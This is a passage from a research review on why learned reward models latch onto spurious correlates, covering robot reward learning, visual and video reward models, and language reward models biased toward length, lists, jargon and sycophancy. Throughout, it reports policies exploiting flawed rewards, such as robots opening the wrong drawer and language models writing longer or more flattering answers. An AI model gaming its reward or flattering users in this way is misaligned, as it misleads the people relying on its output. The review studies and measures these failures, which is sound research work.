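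Leaving inputs out by default is therefore risky for a designer. Dropping joint velocities fixed the reaching task, but dropping the food variables ruined the feeding task, and in both cases someone had to know beforehand which inputs were relevant.

### Supplying a ready-made feature

In the scratching task, the policy still did not scratch when the reward model was given more comparisons, a larger network, error-free labels and all the causal variables, and the irrelevant variables were removed.

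The true reward counts a scratch only when the tool touches the arm within a certain radius of the itch, the point of contact has moved more than a minimum distance since the last contact, and the force stays under a limit. The inputs already contained every quantity needed to check these conditions, including the tool's previous position, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single variable, "scratched", that records whether the conditions are met.

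They suspect that the model relies on a few variables that track the reward throughout a recording, and so never learns a relation in which each variable matters only in context. The gradients of the learned reward support this, because they stay nearly constant over time when they should change with the situation. Hermann and colleagues later found that networks rely most on the features that are easiest to extract, which is also consistent with this explanation. Limited data could also be part of the cause. Recordings of an expert disrupted by random actions may include few cases in which the tool rests motionless on the itch, which are the cases that distinguish touching from scratching.

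The extra variable also nearly gives the reward model the answer, because it encodes the hardest term of the true reward. A designer who can write that variable has already solved the difficult part of specifying the task. The experiment shows that the form of an input can matter as much as its presence, but it doesn't show how to find good forms.

### Label errors and network size

To study labelling errors, the researchers replaced the perfect labeller with one that sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so most errors occurred on near-ties. Although fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, policies got worse, and they got worse still when the dataset grew from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. In the feeding task, labelling errors and irrelevant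 inputs together harmed policies more than either did alone.

This is odd, because the Bradley–Terry loss assumes errors of exactly this kind. The paper suggests that a larger set contains more similar recordings and therefore more mislabelled pairs, but the measured share of wrong labels rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%. The small number of distinct recordings seems a more likely cause, because the extra comparisons mostly pair similar behaviour again, and a network can fit the errors among them using any input that happens to vary.

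Human errors are probably not this simple. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in simulated walking and running tasks, sometimes at random and sometimes according to features of the recordings. They trained with RIME, a method that filters out suspicious labels. On HalfCheetah with 30% of labels flipped, the final return was 473 when the flips were random but 182 when they fell on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally. On Walker, random flips gave the lower return, 363 against 498 for flips on almost equally scored pairs, and returns varied widely between runs. Structured errors are therefore often, but not always, harder to filter out. Li and colleagues did not vary the inputs, so the evidence that errors and irrelevant inputs compound each other still comes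 only from the earlier study.

The evidence that larger networks cause failures got weaker as the original work developed. The abstract of the workshop version lists increasing model capacity as a source of failure, alongside spurious features. The abstract of the ICLR version lists irrelevant inputs, label noise and missing inputs, but not capacity. In the feeding task, larger networks steadily helped when trained on the most data. In the reaching task, increasing network size helped at first, but further increases led to worse results than the smallest network. With the smallest dataset, larger networks hurt performance, as expected from ordinary overfitting.

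### Reading a learned reward directly

Training a policy to find out whether a reward is wrong is slow, so the researchers also tried two ways to inspect the reward function itself.

Gradient saliency measures how much the reward changes when one input changes slightly, by calculating ∂R/∂(s, a) for every state variable and action component at each time step. It revealed the slope in angular velocity. The slope was small and looked like a problem only when compared with a second map, which showed how widely each input varied over the policy's behaviour. In the feeding task, a correct reward's gradient would change sign as the spoon passes the mouth, but the learned reward's gradient stayed nearly constant.

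Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) introduced the method in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* and also found its main weakness. They trained a reward model on a grid world in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. Saliency suggested that the model ignored where the goal had been before the move, and hand-made test cases confirmed that it had instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they added a second goal to the grid, the model's outputs changed completely, but policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Saliency can therefore identify what a reward model responds to without showing whether a policy will fail because of it.

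The EPIC distance, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compares a learned reward R with the true one without training a policy. It first removes differences that leave the best policy unchanged. The important kind is shaping, a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. To cancel it, EPIC replaces R with

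C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

A distance of 0 means the adjusted rewards correlate perfectly, 0.707 means no correlation, and 1 means they are exactly opposed. Tien and colleagues calculated the learned reward's distance from the true reward twice, once on the data used to train the reward model and once on the states that came up during policy training.

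| Learned reward | Distance on reward-training data | Distance on policy-training states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All causal inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the training data, the reward learned from noisy labels looks better than the one learned from perfect labels, and the larger network's reward looks better than the smaller one's. Both rankings reverse on the policy's states. The reversal is slight for noise, since all four distances correspond to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97. It is greater for network size, where the larger network's reward has a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward on the training data but none on the policy's states. Only the effect of the missing food input is obvious on both sets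 of data.

Gleave and colleagues reported that EPIC gave similar results across a range of comparison sets. They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose, but the limit contains a factor K that must be large enough to cover every transition the optimised policies make. If a policy spins at speeds that the comparison set hardly contains, K becomes very large and the limit is too loose to be useful. The reversals are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they make EPIC less convenient, because finding the right states requires training the policy that EPIC was meant to make unnecessary.

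Another difficulty with learned rewards is that EPIC pairs states at random to cancel shaping, so it may have to compute the reward for a household robot teleporting across a room. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) use a model of the environment to draw next states that are approximately possible. Their distance predicted policy performance better than EPIC did in a navigation task and a robot-arm task. Tien and colleagues mention this distance as worth trying but did not test it.

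### Keeping the policy near the training data

If a bad reward draws the policy towards unfamiliar states, a natural remedy is to penalize the policy for visiting them. The researchers trained a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the reward model's training data from the states and actions of a policy trained on the learned reward. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence, the measure of drift introduced earlier. For feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with all the inputs and 45.7 with the food hidden. The estimate is an imperfect warning sign, since removing the irrelevant inputs in feeding raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 without improving the policy.

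They then subtracted the discriminator's estimate, multiplied by a strength between 0.01 and 10, from the learned reward. No strength helped, and policies ended up worse than before. The discriminator stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could exploit the penalty as well as the learned reward, by finding behaviour that the discriminator misclassified as familiar.

That result counts against a frozen discriminator more than against staying close to known behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises a policy when the states and actions it visits differ from those of a reference policy, using the χ² divergence, which weighs large departures more heavily than KL does. Without a penalty, policies exploited the flawed reward in every environment tested, and the χ² penalty reduced the problem. Limiting only the choice of action in each state was less reliable, and in glucose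 monitoring and pandemic control it brought no improvement over the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the method assumes the flawed reward has a known correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. The penalty's strength is then σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the flawed reward, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

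Tien and colleagues also tried collecting fresh comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs of the current policy, used the true reward to compare them with one another and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. Fresh comparisons had worked for Christiano and colleagues, so the benefit evidently depends on the task or on details of the procedure.

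### How far the findings carry

The researchers chose the three main tasks because reward learning goes wrong there, so the results show how it can fail, but not how often. Every label came from a formula, every input was a short list of numbers, and with only three runs per setting, chance could have affected the results. Tien and colleagues released code and data for reaching, HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander, including a version of the reaching data without the irrelevant inputs. Later researchers have mostly tested the idea in new settings instead of repeating the original experiments.

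*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) added random noise inputs to the states of simulated robots. On a running task with 1,000 comparisons, the return fell from 765 with no added inputs to 109 when 95% of the inputs were noise. With 90% noise, raising the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 increased the return only from 176 to 277. The paper's method removes most connections from the networks' input layers, then repeatedly prunes the weakest remaining ones and grows new ones where the gradient is largest. At 90% noise, it raised the return from 238 to 385.

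These added inputs are independent of the preferences, so they can mislead a reward model only through chance patterns. The policy also receives them, and much of the harm seems to occur in the policy. Pruning only the reward model brought the return to 265, and pruning only the policy's networks brought it to 327. Tien and colleagues' score comparisons better separate harm to the reward model from harm to the policy.

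*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026) supplied the missing human labels. In it, a simulated robot arm chooses its actions by search. At each step, a planner samples 256 short action sequences around what a competent imitation policy would do, scores them with a learned reward and executes an average weighted towards the high scorers. Searching harder gives the top scorers more weight. The planner predicts motion with the true simulator, so prediction errors cannot explain a failure.

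One author compared 300 pairs of clips of a drawer-opening task without seeing their true scores, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they ranked. With a reward trained on those labels, the gentlest search opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs. Harder search opened it in none, although the imitation policy alone succeeded every time. More labels did not reliably fix this. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but on a plate-sliding task it still cut the return from 977 to 319.

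Bakshi and Bose's study confirms the gap between accuracy and behaviour but not its cause, because they do not identify which inputs caused their reward models' errors. They prove that the true gain from searching can fall short of the predicted gain by up to σ√χ², where σ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the plans under consideration and χ² measures how far the search moves from the original plans. The relevant σ is the one measured on the planner's own proposals. When they estimated it from 100 ranked pairs of these proposals and limited the search accordingly, the robot kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. The method cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person doing the ranking.

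*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) also studies this problem in small grid worlds, and Hwang and colleagues study it in manipulation tasks where size and colour coincide. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a language model to discard irrelevant features before a simulated arm learns its reward. Camera images don't come with such a list of features to prune. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robots optimised against visual rewards increasingly performed the right action on the wrong object, even as success rates rose and the reward models still looked accurate.

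## Are reward models that see images more prone to spurious correlates?

A list of state variables can give the size of a cube directly, but a network given an image has to estimate the size from pixels, and its estimate will contain errors. As in the earlier example with noisy inputs, such errors shift weight onto clean correlates. Every camera frame contains many of these, including colours, the background, the camera angle and the robot's own body, and a network can often extract them more easily than the property people care about.

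Images should make a reward model more prone to spurious correlates whenever the correlate is easier to extract than the cause. The closest to a direct test is Hwang and colleagues' swap test with cubes, in which reward models were far less accurate with images than with state variables. The labels didn't distinguish size from colour, so the result depended on which cue each network could use more easily. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the image models used a convolutional network and the state models used a fully connected one.

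Background colour had a similar effect. In a simulated pushing task, the preferred clips all had a blue background and the rejected clips a grey one. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on images ranked only 23.3% of pairs correctly. When the task included a wall, it ranked 11.3% correctly, so its scores mostly followed the background.

Both experiments used simulated comparisons with a perfect correlation built in. Many reward models that see images now start from networks pretrained on large sets of images and text, and this pretraining can introduce spurious correlates that did not come from the preference data.

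### Similarity to a description

The simplest way to get a reward from a pretrained network needs no comparisons at all. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content, and training gives an image and its own caption similar embeddings. The researchers rendered a simulated humanoid, embedded the picture, and compared it with the embedding of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is the cosine similarity

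R = g · s,

where s is the picture's embedding and g the sentence's, both scaled to length 1.

This reward involves no preference labels, so it can't pick up a correlation from them. But everything in the picture affects s, including the floor and the lighting, so two pictures of the same pose can get different rewards.

Their partial remedy is a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, in this case "a humanoid robot". If b is its embedding, the line through b and g runs from a robot in general to a kneeling robot. The method moves the picture's embedding towards the nearest point on that line, proj(s), before comparing it with the goal:

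R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖².

With α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the embedding's position along the line counts, so a change of background affects the score only if it moves the embedding along the line. For example, if captions about kneeling usually came with pictures of churches, a church in the background could still raise the score. The projection can also remove something relevant, so the researchers treated α as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

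In the kneeling task, the robot's success depended heavily on how the simulation looked. The trained robot knelt in 36% of trials with the simulator's default colours, in 91% with more realistic colours for the robot and its surroundings, and in 100% when the researchers also moved the camera. The physics and the sentence stayed the same. The lower success with default colours is probably due to noise, because CLIP measures the pose badly when the rendering looks unlike the photographs in its training data. Nothing shows that the reward followed some other property instead of the pose, so this isn't clear evidence of a spurious correlate. The robot also had trouble with poses that look alike. It learned five of eight poses perfectly, but it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of trials and never learned to cross its arms. Both poses look much like standing.

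Encoder size made the largest difference. Each CLIP model was tested in only two training runs, and the robot learned to kneel in both runs with the largest model but in neither run with any of three smaller ones. The EPIC distance between the rewards and human labels fell smoothly as the models grew, so the jump in success came from how policy training responded to a gradually improving reward. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) also found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and more capable agents in two other visual domains.

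Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable models to overcome most of these limitations. Newer reward models, trained on robot video, handle many more scenes and tasks but still have trouble identifying which object an instruction refers to.

### Reward models trained on robot video

A video reward model takes an instruction and a recording of a robot, and scores how well the robot carried out the instruction. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes can score them correctly while ignoring the instruction.

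*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure by pairing videos of successes with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets the top score of 5 if the instruction was to do that, but a 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. Because the two examples have identical pixels, a reward model cannot use the background, the camera or the robot's body to tell them apart. *RoboReward* also cuts successful videos short to create examples of partial progress.

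They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without these additions. The table shows the average error on the five-point scale, first on the whole benchmark and then on RoboArena. RoboArena is a collection of real trials on one type of robot, and it already includes natural failures.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
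| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

In the last row, every training video from outside RoboArena is a success. A model could fit that data by giving a 5 to anything that doesn't look like RoboArena's robot, which would make the robot's body a spurious correlate. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because the model had also never seen the changed instructions or shortened videos that the benchmark contains. Testing on RoboArena alone would have missed the problem, whatever its cause.

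Accuracy also varies between data sources. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.665, but its error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one source and 1.366 on another. Each source has its own robot, scenes, cameras and tasks, so the differences in error can't be traced to any one of these factors.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, relied on varied training data. They trained a model on over a million videos from 21 types of robot and from people, then tested it on 976 new videos from three institutions. The test videos showed six bodies, including human hands, three of which were absent from the training data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the final scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts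 at the same task. Robometer reached 0.64, and the better of the two RoboReward models reached 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so much of its advantage came from the additional data. Because the test changes robots, cameras and scenes together, it shows general transfer but not the separate effect of a new viewpoint or background.

Video also adds elapsed time as a correlate, which single images don't have. Like many such models, Robometer learns from successful demonstrations in which frame t of T has a progress label of t/T. A score that rose with time would fit these labels well and pass a standard test, which measures the correlation between score and time in successful videos. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels got 0.93 on that test but 0.31 for ordering attempts. Adding comparisons between videos to the training raised the ordering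 result to 0.54, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64, while the correlation with time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate success from cues of this kind. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, with labels for when each condition of a task starts or stops being true. In some videos, the robot makes a wiping motion but the stain remains. In others, it grasps, carries and releases an object correctly but puts it in the wrong place.

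The evaluation covered 27 models and prompting methods. General-purpose vision-language models lowered their score much more often after an object was dropped than at other times, but barely more often after one was placed in the wrong location. Models trained for robotics reacted to wrong placements more often, yet each detected at most half of them. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress to any model that doesn't check the location against the instruction.

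The benchmark also includes views that hide the decisive part of the scene, a visual version of the hidden food variables. Over a third of the single-camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task, and no model's output indicated when the decisive view was missing. Extra cameras helped somewhat, with one 3-billion-parameter model identifying the direction of 41% of changes in progress from a single view and 58% from several.

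### What happens when a policy optimises a visual reward

These errors matter more once a policy trains on the score. In one *CriticHack* task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Training the policy on Robometer's estimate of success raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

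Robometer had looked accurate on the original policy's attempts, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures achieved very little. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

The effect follows from the usual objective with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy multiplies the probability of each behaviour by e^(r/β) and rescales, so for weak optimisation the share p of an outcome changes as

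d log p / d(1/β) = average reward of that outcome − average reward of all attempts.

Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average and successes scored 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes became more common because they scored well above average. A reward model can thus rank successes above a particular failure and still reinforce that failure.

A second task, stacking a red cube on a block, had a more obvious distractor, a decoy cube of nearly the same red next to the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same bias favoured the target, and training reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero. Testing only the swapped arrangement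 would have made the reward model look sound.

The drawer result also held on a physical robot. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and policies trained on task completion in 10.0%.

### Text shortcuts in models that also receive images

When a system answers questions about pictures, its reward model receives an image, a question and an answer. Whether the answer is true often depends on the image, but the text contains the easier cues.

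Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such reward models on three datasets. In VLFeedback, an AI model judged the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers are good answers with false details added. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers. The researchers then removed the images and measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Images available | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
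| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The text alone is nearly enough to predict the labels. In POVID, the false details often describe things the question didn't ask about, so a model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant description. Length explains only a little of the remaining accuracy.

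These cues did not transfer to other datasets. Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Training on more data of the same kind made almost no difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions got 78.8% on the other datasets, and one trained on 79,000 got 79.3%.

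One test of reliance on text split each unfamiliar dataset into pairs that a text-only model ranked correctly and pairs it got wrong. The model with images was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the second group. Some of this gap would appear even without a shortcut, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. The accuracy of the text-only models on familiar data is stronger evidence of a shortcut.

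Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the full one and weights each pair by

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss).

Pairs that require the image get more weight. A pair's weight is 0.83 if the text-only loss is 1.5 and the full model's loss is 0.3, but 0.5 if both losses are 0.3. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method doesn't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate preferences about the text, so it also reduces the weight of pairs in which one answer is badly written.

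The shortcut also affected which answers were chosen. The researchers generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The score on one benchmark was 73.3 without any selection. Selecting with the ordinary model trained on POVID lowered it to 69.6, while the reweighted model raised it to 73.8.

Reward models for generated images instead compare two pictures made for the same prompt. The prompt alone can't favour either picture, so any shortcut has to involve the pictures, such as a style that people tend to like whatever they asked for. Li and colleagues suggest that an image-only model could replace the text-only one when the shortcut is visual, but they don't test this.

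### How the encoder changes the available cues

A reward model can use only the image details that its vision encoder passes on. RoboReward and the models of Li and colleagues freeze a pretrained vision encoder and train the layers after it, so those layers cannot recover a detail the encoder has discarded. Fine-tuning the encoder could restore the detail, but it could also make a spurious correlate in the training data easier to use.

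The most informative comparison on identical data is in *Robometer*. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and the general-purpose vision-language model they had built it from on the same 11,000 videos of robot failures and corrections. They did this once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For ordering attempts, the general-purpose model reached a Kendall's τ of 0.10 with full fine-tuning and 0.07 with LoRA, while Robometer reached 0.80 and 0.79. The models' earlier training affected the results far more than the number of weights updated. The general-purpose model's scores still correlated with time at about 0.7, so it had learned that scores should rise during a video without learning to tell good attempts from bad ones.

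They also replaced the vision-language model with a 500-million-parameter version of ReWiND, an earlier video reward model, and trained it on the same data. Kendall's τ fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The two networks differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so this comparison can't show which difference caused the drop.

Li and colleagues held the preference data fixed and varied how finely their model divided each image. Finer division usually improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, as we would expect if the model ignores images partly because their details are hard to extract. But raising the maximum from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the reliance on text.

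These comparisons show which networks rank attempts or transfer better, but not which encoder relies less on a particular visual cue. None of them tests two encoders trained on the same preferences after reversing a correlate such as background colour.

An encoder can also focus on individual objects instead of the whole image. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that rewards based on tracked objects respond to changes that a similarity score for the whole image averages out. *CriticHack* tested a related idea by changing the frames instead of the reward model. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the frames, and had Robometer score them. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. Re-rendering without moving the objects back did not help,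 so the benefit came from removing the cue. The method needs a simulator for training, but the resulting policies also worked on the physical robot, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits the training images but keeps their progress labels the same. The edits add or remove bystander objects, alter small parts of the background, or put something like a hand or a box in front of the scene. They teach the model that such changes don't affect progress, but they cover only the changes that somebody thought to include.

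Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, try to avoid listing nuisances. Their system, DiTaR, first learns to predict how a scene will change from the current frame, the instruction and a small code extracted from the video. Because the instruction already conveys the task, the code mostly has to carry everything else. The researchers then freeze this part and train a second code to replace the instruction. The reward depends only on the second code, and rises when that code becomes more predictable given the task and the recent frames.

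On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, policies succeeded in 56.8% of trials with the task's own reward alone, 65.2% with ReWiND's reward added, and 94.3% with DiTaR's added. Two other video-based rewards reduced success to 39.9% and 13.1%, so a poor visual reward can be worse than none. DiTaR also trained on much more varied video than the other methods, which could account for some of its lead. It separates relevant from irrelevant details based on the instruction, so its reward could ignore a detail that matters but that the instruction doesn't suggest, such as a cup that the arm should not knock over.

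## What do reward models for language rely on besides quality?

In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues could delete angular velocity from the inputs without changing the others. Length, list formatting, confidence and agreement with the user can't be removed from a written answer this way, because they are properties of the same words that carry its content. For example, writing "is" instead of "may be" makes an answer sound more confident, but it also changes the claim. Whether "You're right" is flattery or the correct reply depends on whether the user is right.

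Language models can also easily exploit correlates in text by making their answers longer, tidier or more flattering.

### Length

Length was the first of these correlates that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT, where human raters labelled the answers; Stack, where the labels came from upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, where a language model wrote one good and one bad reply on request. They then optimised language models with 7 billion parameters against these reward models.

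Optimisation made answers longer in all three cases. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. Language models acting as simulated raters then compared each trained policy with the original model.

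| Comparisons | Mean tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The last two columns suggest that the policies gained little from the learned rewards that they could not have gained from a reward based only on length. But length alone does not explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training towards a target length must have changed the answers in other ways, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and towards fuller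 description.

The reward models were the main source of the length bias. The WebGPT model ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the training pairs so that longer answers won as often as they lost reduced the correlation to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, barely above guessing. The linear analysis of Moya and colleagues predicts a correlation near zero here. In that analysis, training stops where the covariance between score differences and length differences is proportional to the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers, which balancing sets to zero. On RLCD, however, the same balancing left a correlation of 0.62, so something other than the average length difference sustained it.

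Newer reward models still show this correlation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested five reward models, four of them state of the art, and found an average absolute correlation of 0.316 between score and length on a common set of instructions. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether a model relies on length, because better answers may also be longer.

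### Rewriting one property at a time

A causal test would change the length of an answer and nothing else. In practice a language model has to do the rewriting, and it changes other things along the way. Asked to lengthen an answer, it may also correct a typo, replace plain words with its own favourites and smooth the grammar. The difference in score then mixes two effects:

score(longer rewrite) − score(original) = effect of length + effect of the other changes.

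Reber and colleagues proposed a correction called RATE, which uses two rewrites. The language model first lengthens the original response, then shortens the longer version. RATE estimates the effect of length by comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose the original scores 5.0, the longer version 5.6 and the reshortened version 5.4. Comparing the longer version with the original would give an effect of 0.6. RATE gives 0.2 and counts the other 0.4 as an effect of rewriting itself.

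The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, but it fails when content is added or removed along with the property. For example, if lengthening an answer adds a useful fact and shortening it removes that fact, RATE counts the value of the fact as an effect of length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used RATE to test five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each property, they wrote pairs of answers to 100 questions and had three people judge every pair. They then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons.

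The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but on only about 15% for lists. The average over all five properties was 39.4%. Three commercial language models that were asked to judge the pairs directly picked the sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

The reward models did not favour sycophancy in this way. They picked the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Similar overall rates therefore don't show that models and people agree on individual pairs. If a person and a reward model choose independently, they will disagree on 50% of pairs when each picks the flattering answer half the time, but on only 18% when each picks the list 90% of the time. The good result for lists therefore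 mostly reflects that people and reward models both nearly always chose them, and is little evidence that the models can tell when a list is unsuitable.

The training data partly explain the reward models' biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the reward models turn small imbalances in the data into large biases.

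Some of that growth comes from their measure, which counts how often an answer scores higher but ignores by how much. A Bradley–Terry model that had learned exactly that jargon wins 54.4% of the time would give it a bonus of only log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. But in pairs that are otherwise equal, it would rank the answer with jargon first every time. An optimiser also responds to the size of the bias, which the count doesn't measure.

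Raising the share of training examples with a spurious pattern from 10% to 90% often makes fine-tuned language models perform worse, but not on every task. Direct preference optimisation can be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning does better on tasks that depend on a long, complex context.

### When readers do care about length and format

One objection to this line of research is that length and format are sometimes part of quality, and the result for lists supports it. Readers can find a step more quickly in a numbered list, and a longer answer may contain more of what they asked for, as Singhal and colleagues concede. A reward model that ignored format entirely would represent those readers' preferences less well.

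Comparing reward model scores with human votes on the same rewritten pair partly answers the objection, because it doesn't assume that a property is spurious. The votes largely match the models' higher scores for lists, but not their higher scores for vague answers. The result depends on who votes, however. Most of the votes came from online workers who each spent a few minutes on an answer to a single question, and they may value tidiness more than someone who has to act on the advice.

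Readers may also have a legitimate preference for longer answers, but only up to a point. They may want 200 words instead of 50, but not 2,000. If most training answers are shorter than the ideal, a reward that keeps rising with length will fit the comparisons well and fail only when a policy writes answers longer than the ideal. The feeding robot's reward had the same fault when it kept rising as the spoon moved behind the mouth. In such cases length is a causal feature, but the model has learned the wrong relationship between length and quality, so removing length from the reward would be a mistake.

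### Formats that mark the correct answer

Formatting that no reader cares about can still predict the label perfectly. RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs for reward models, includes math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct solution put its final answer in a typeset box, while every incorrect one put it under the heading "Answer". They exchanged the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, so this is a swap test for text.

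In one case, a reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. It would have fallen almost to zero if the model had judged by format alone, so the model still judged most pairs by content. But it had evidently relied on format for more than a fifth of them, and nobody could have known this from the original benchmark.

Exchanging the formats is one of 28 changes in *reWordBench* that should not affect how two answers are ranked. Others paraphrase the text, introduce typing errors, or label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of incorrect code "good". Not all of these changes test for correlates, since typing errors may just make the scores noisier. But in many cases Wu and colleagues found accuracy well below 50%, which noise alone cannot explain, as with the swapped cubes. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the best original accuracy was no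 longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Target and spoiler features

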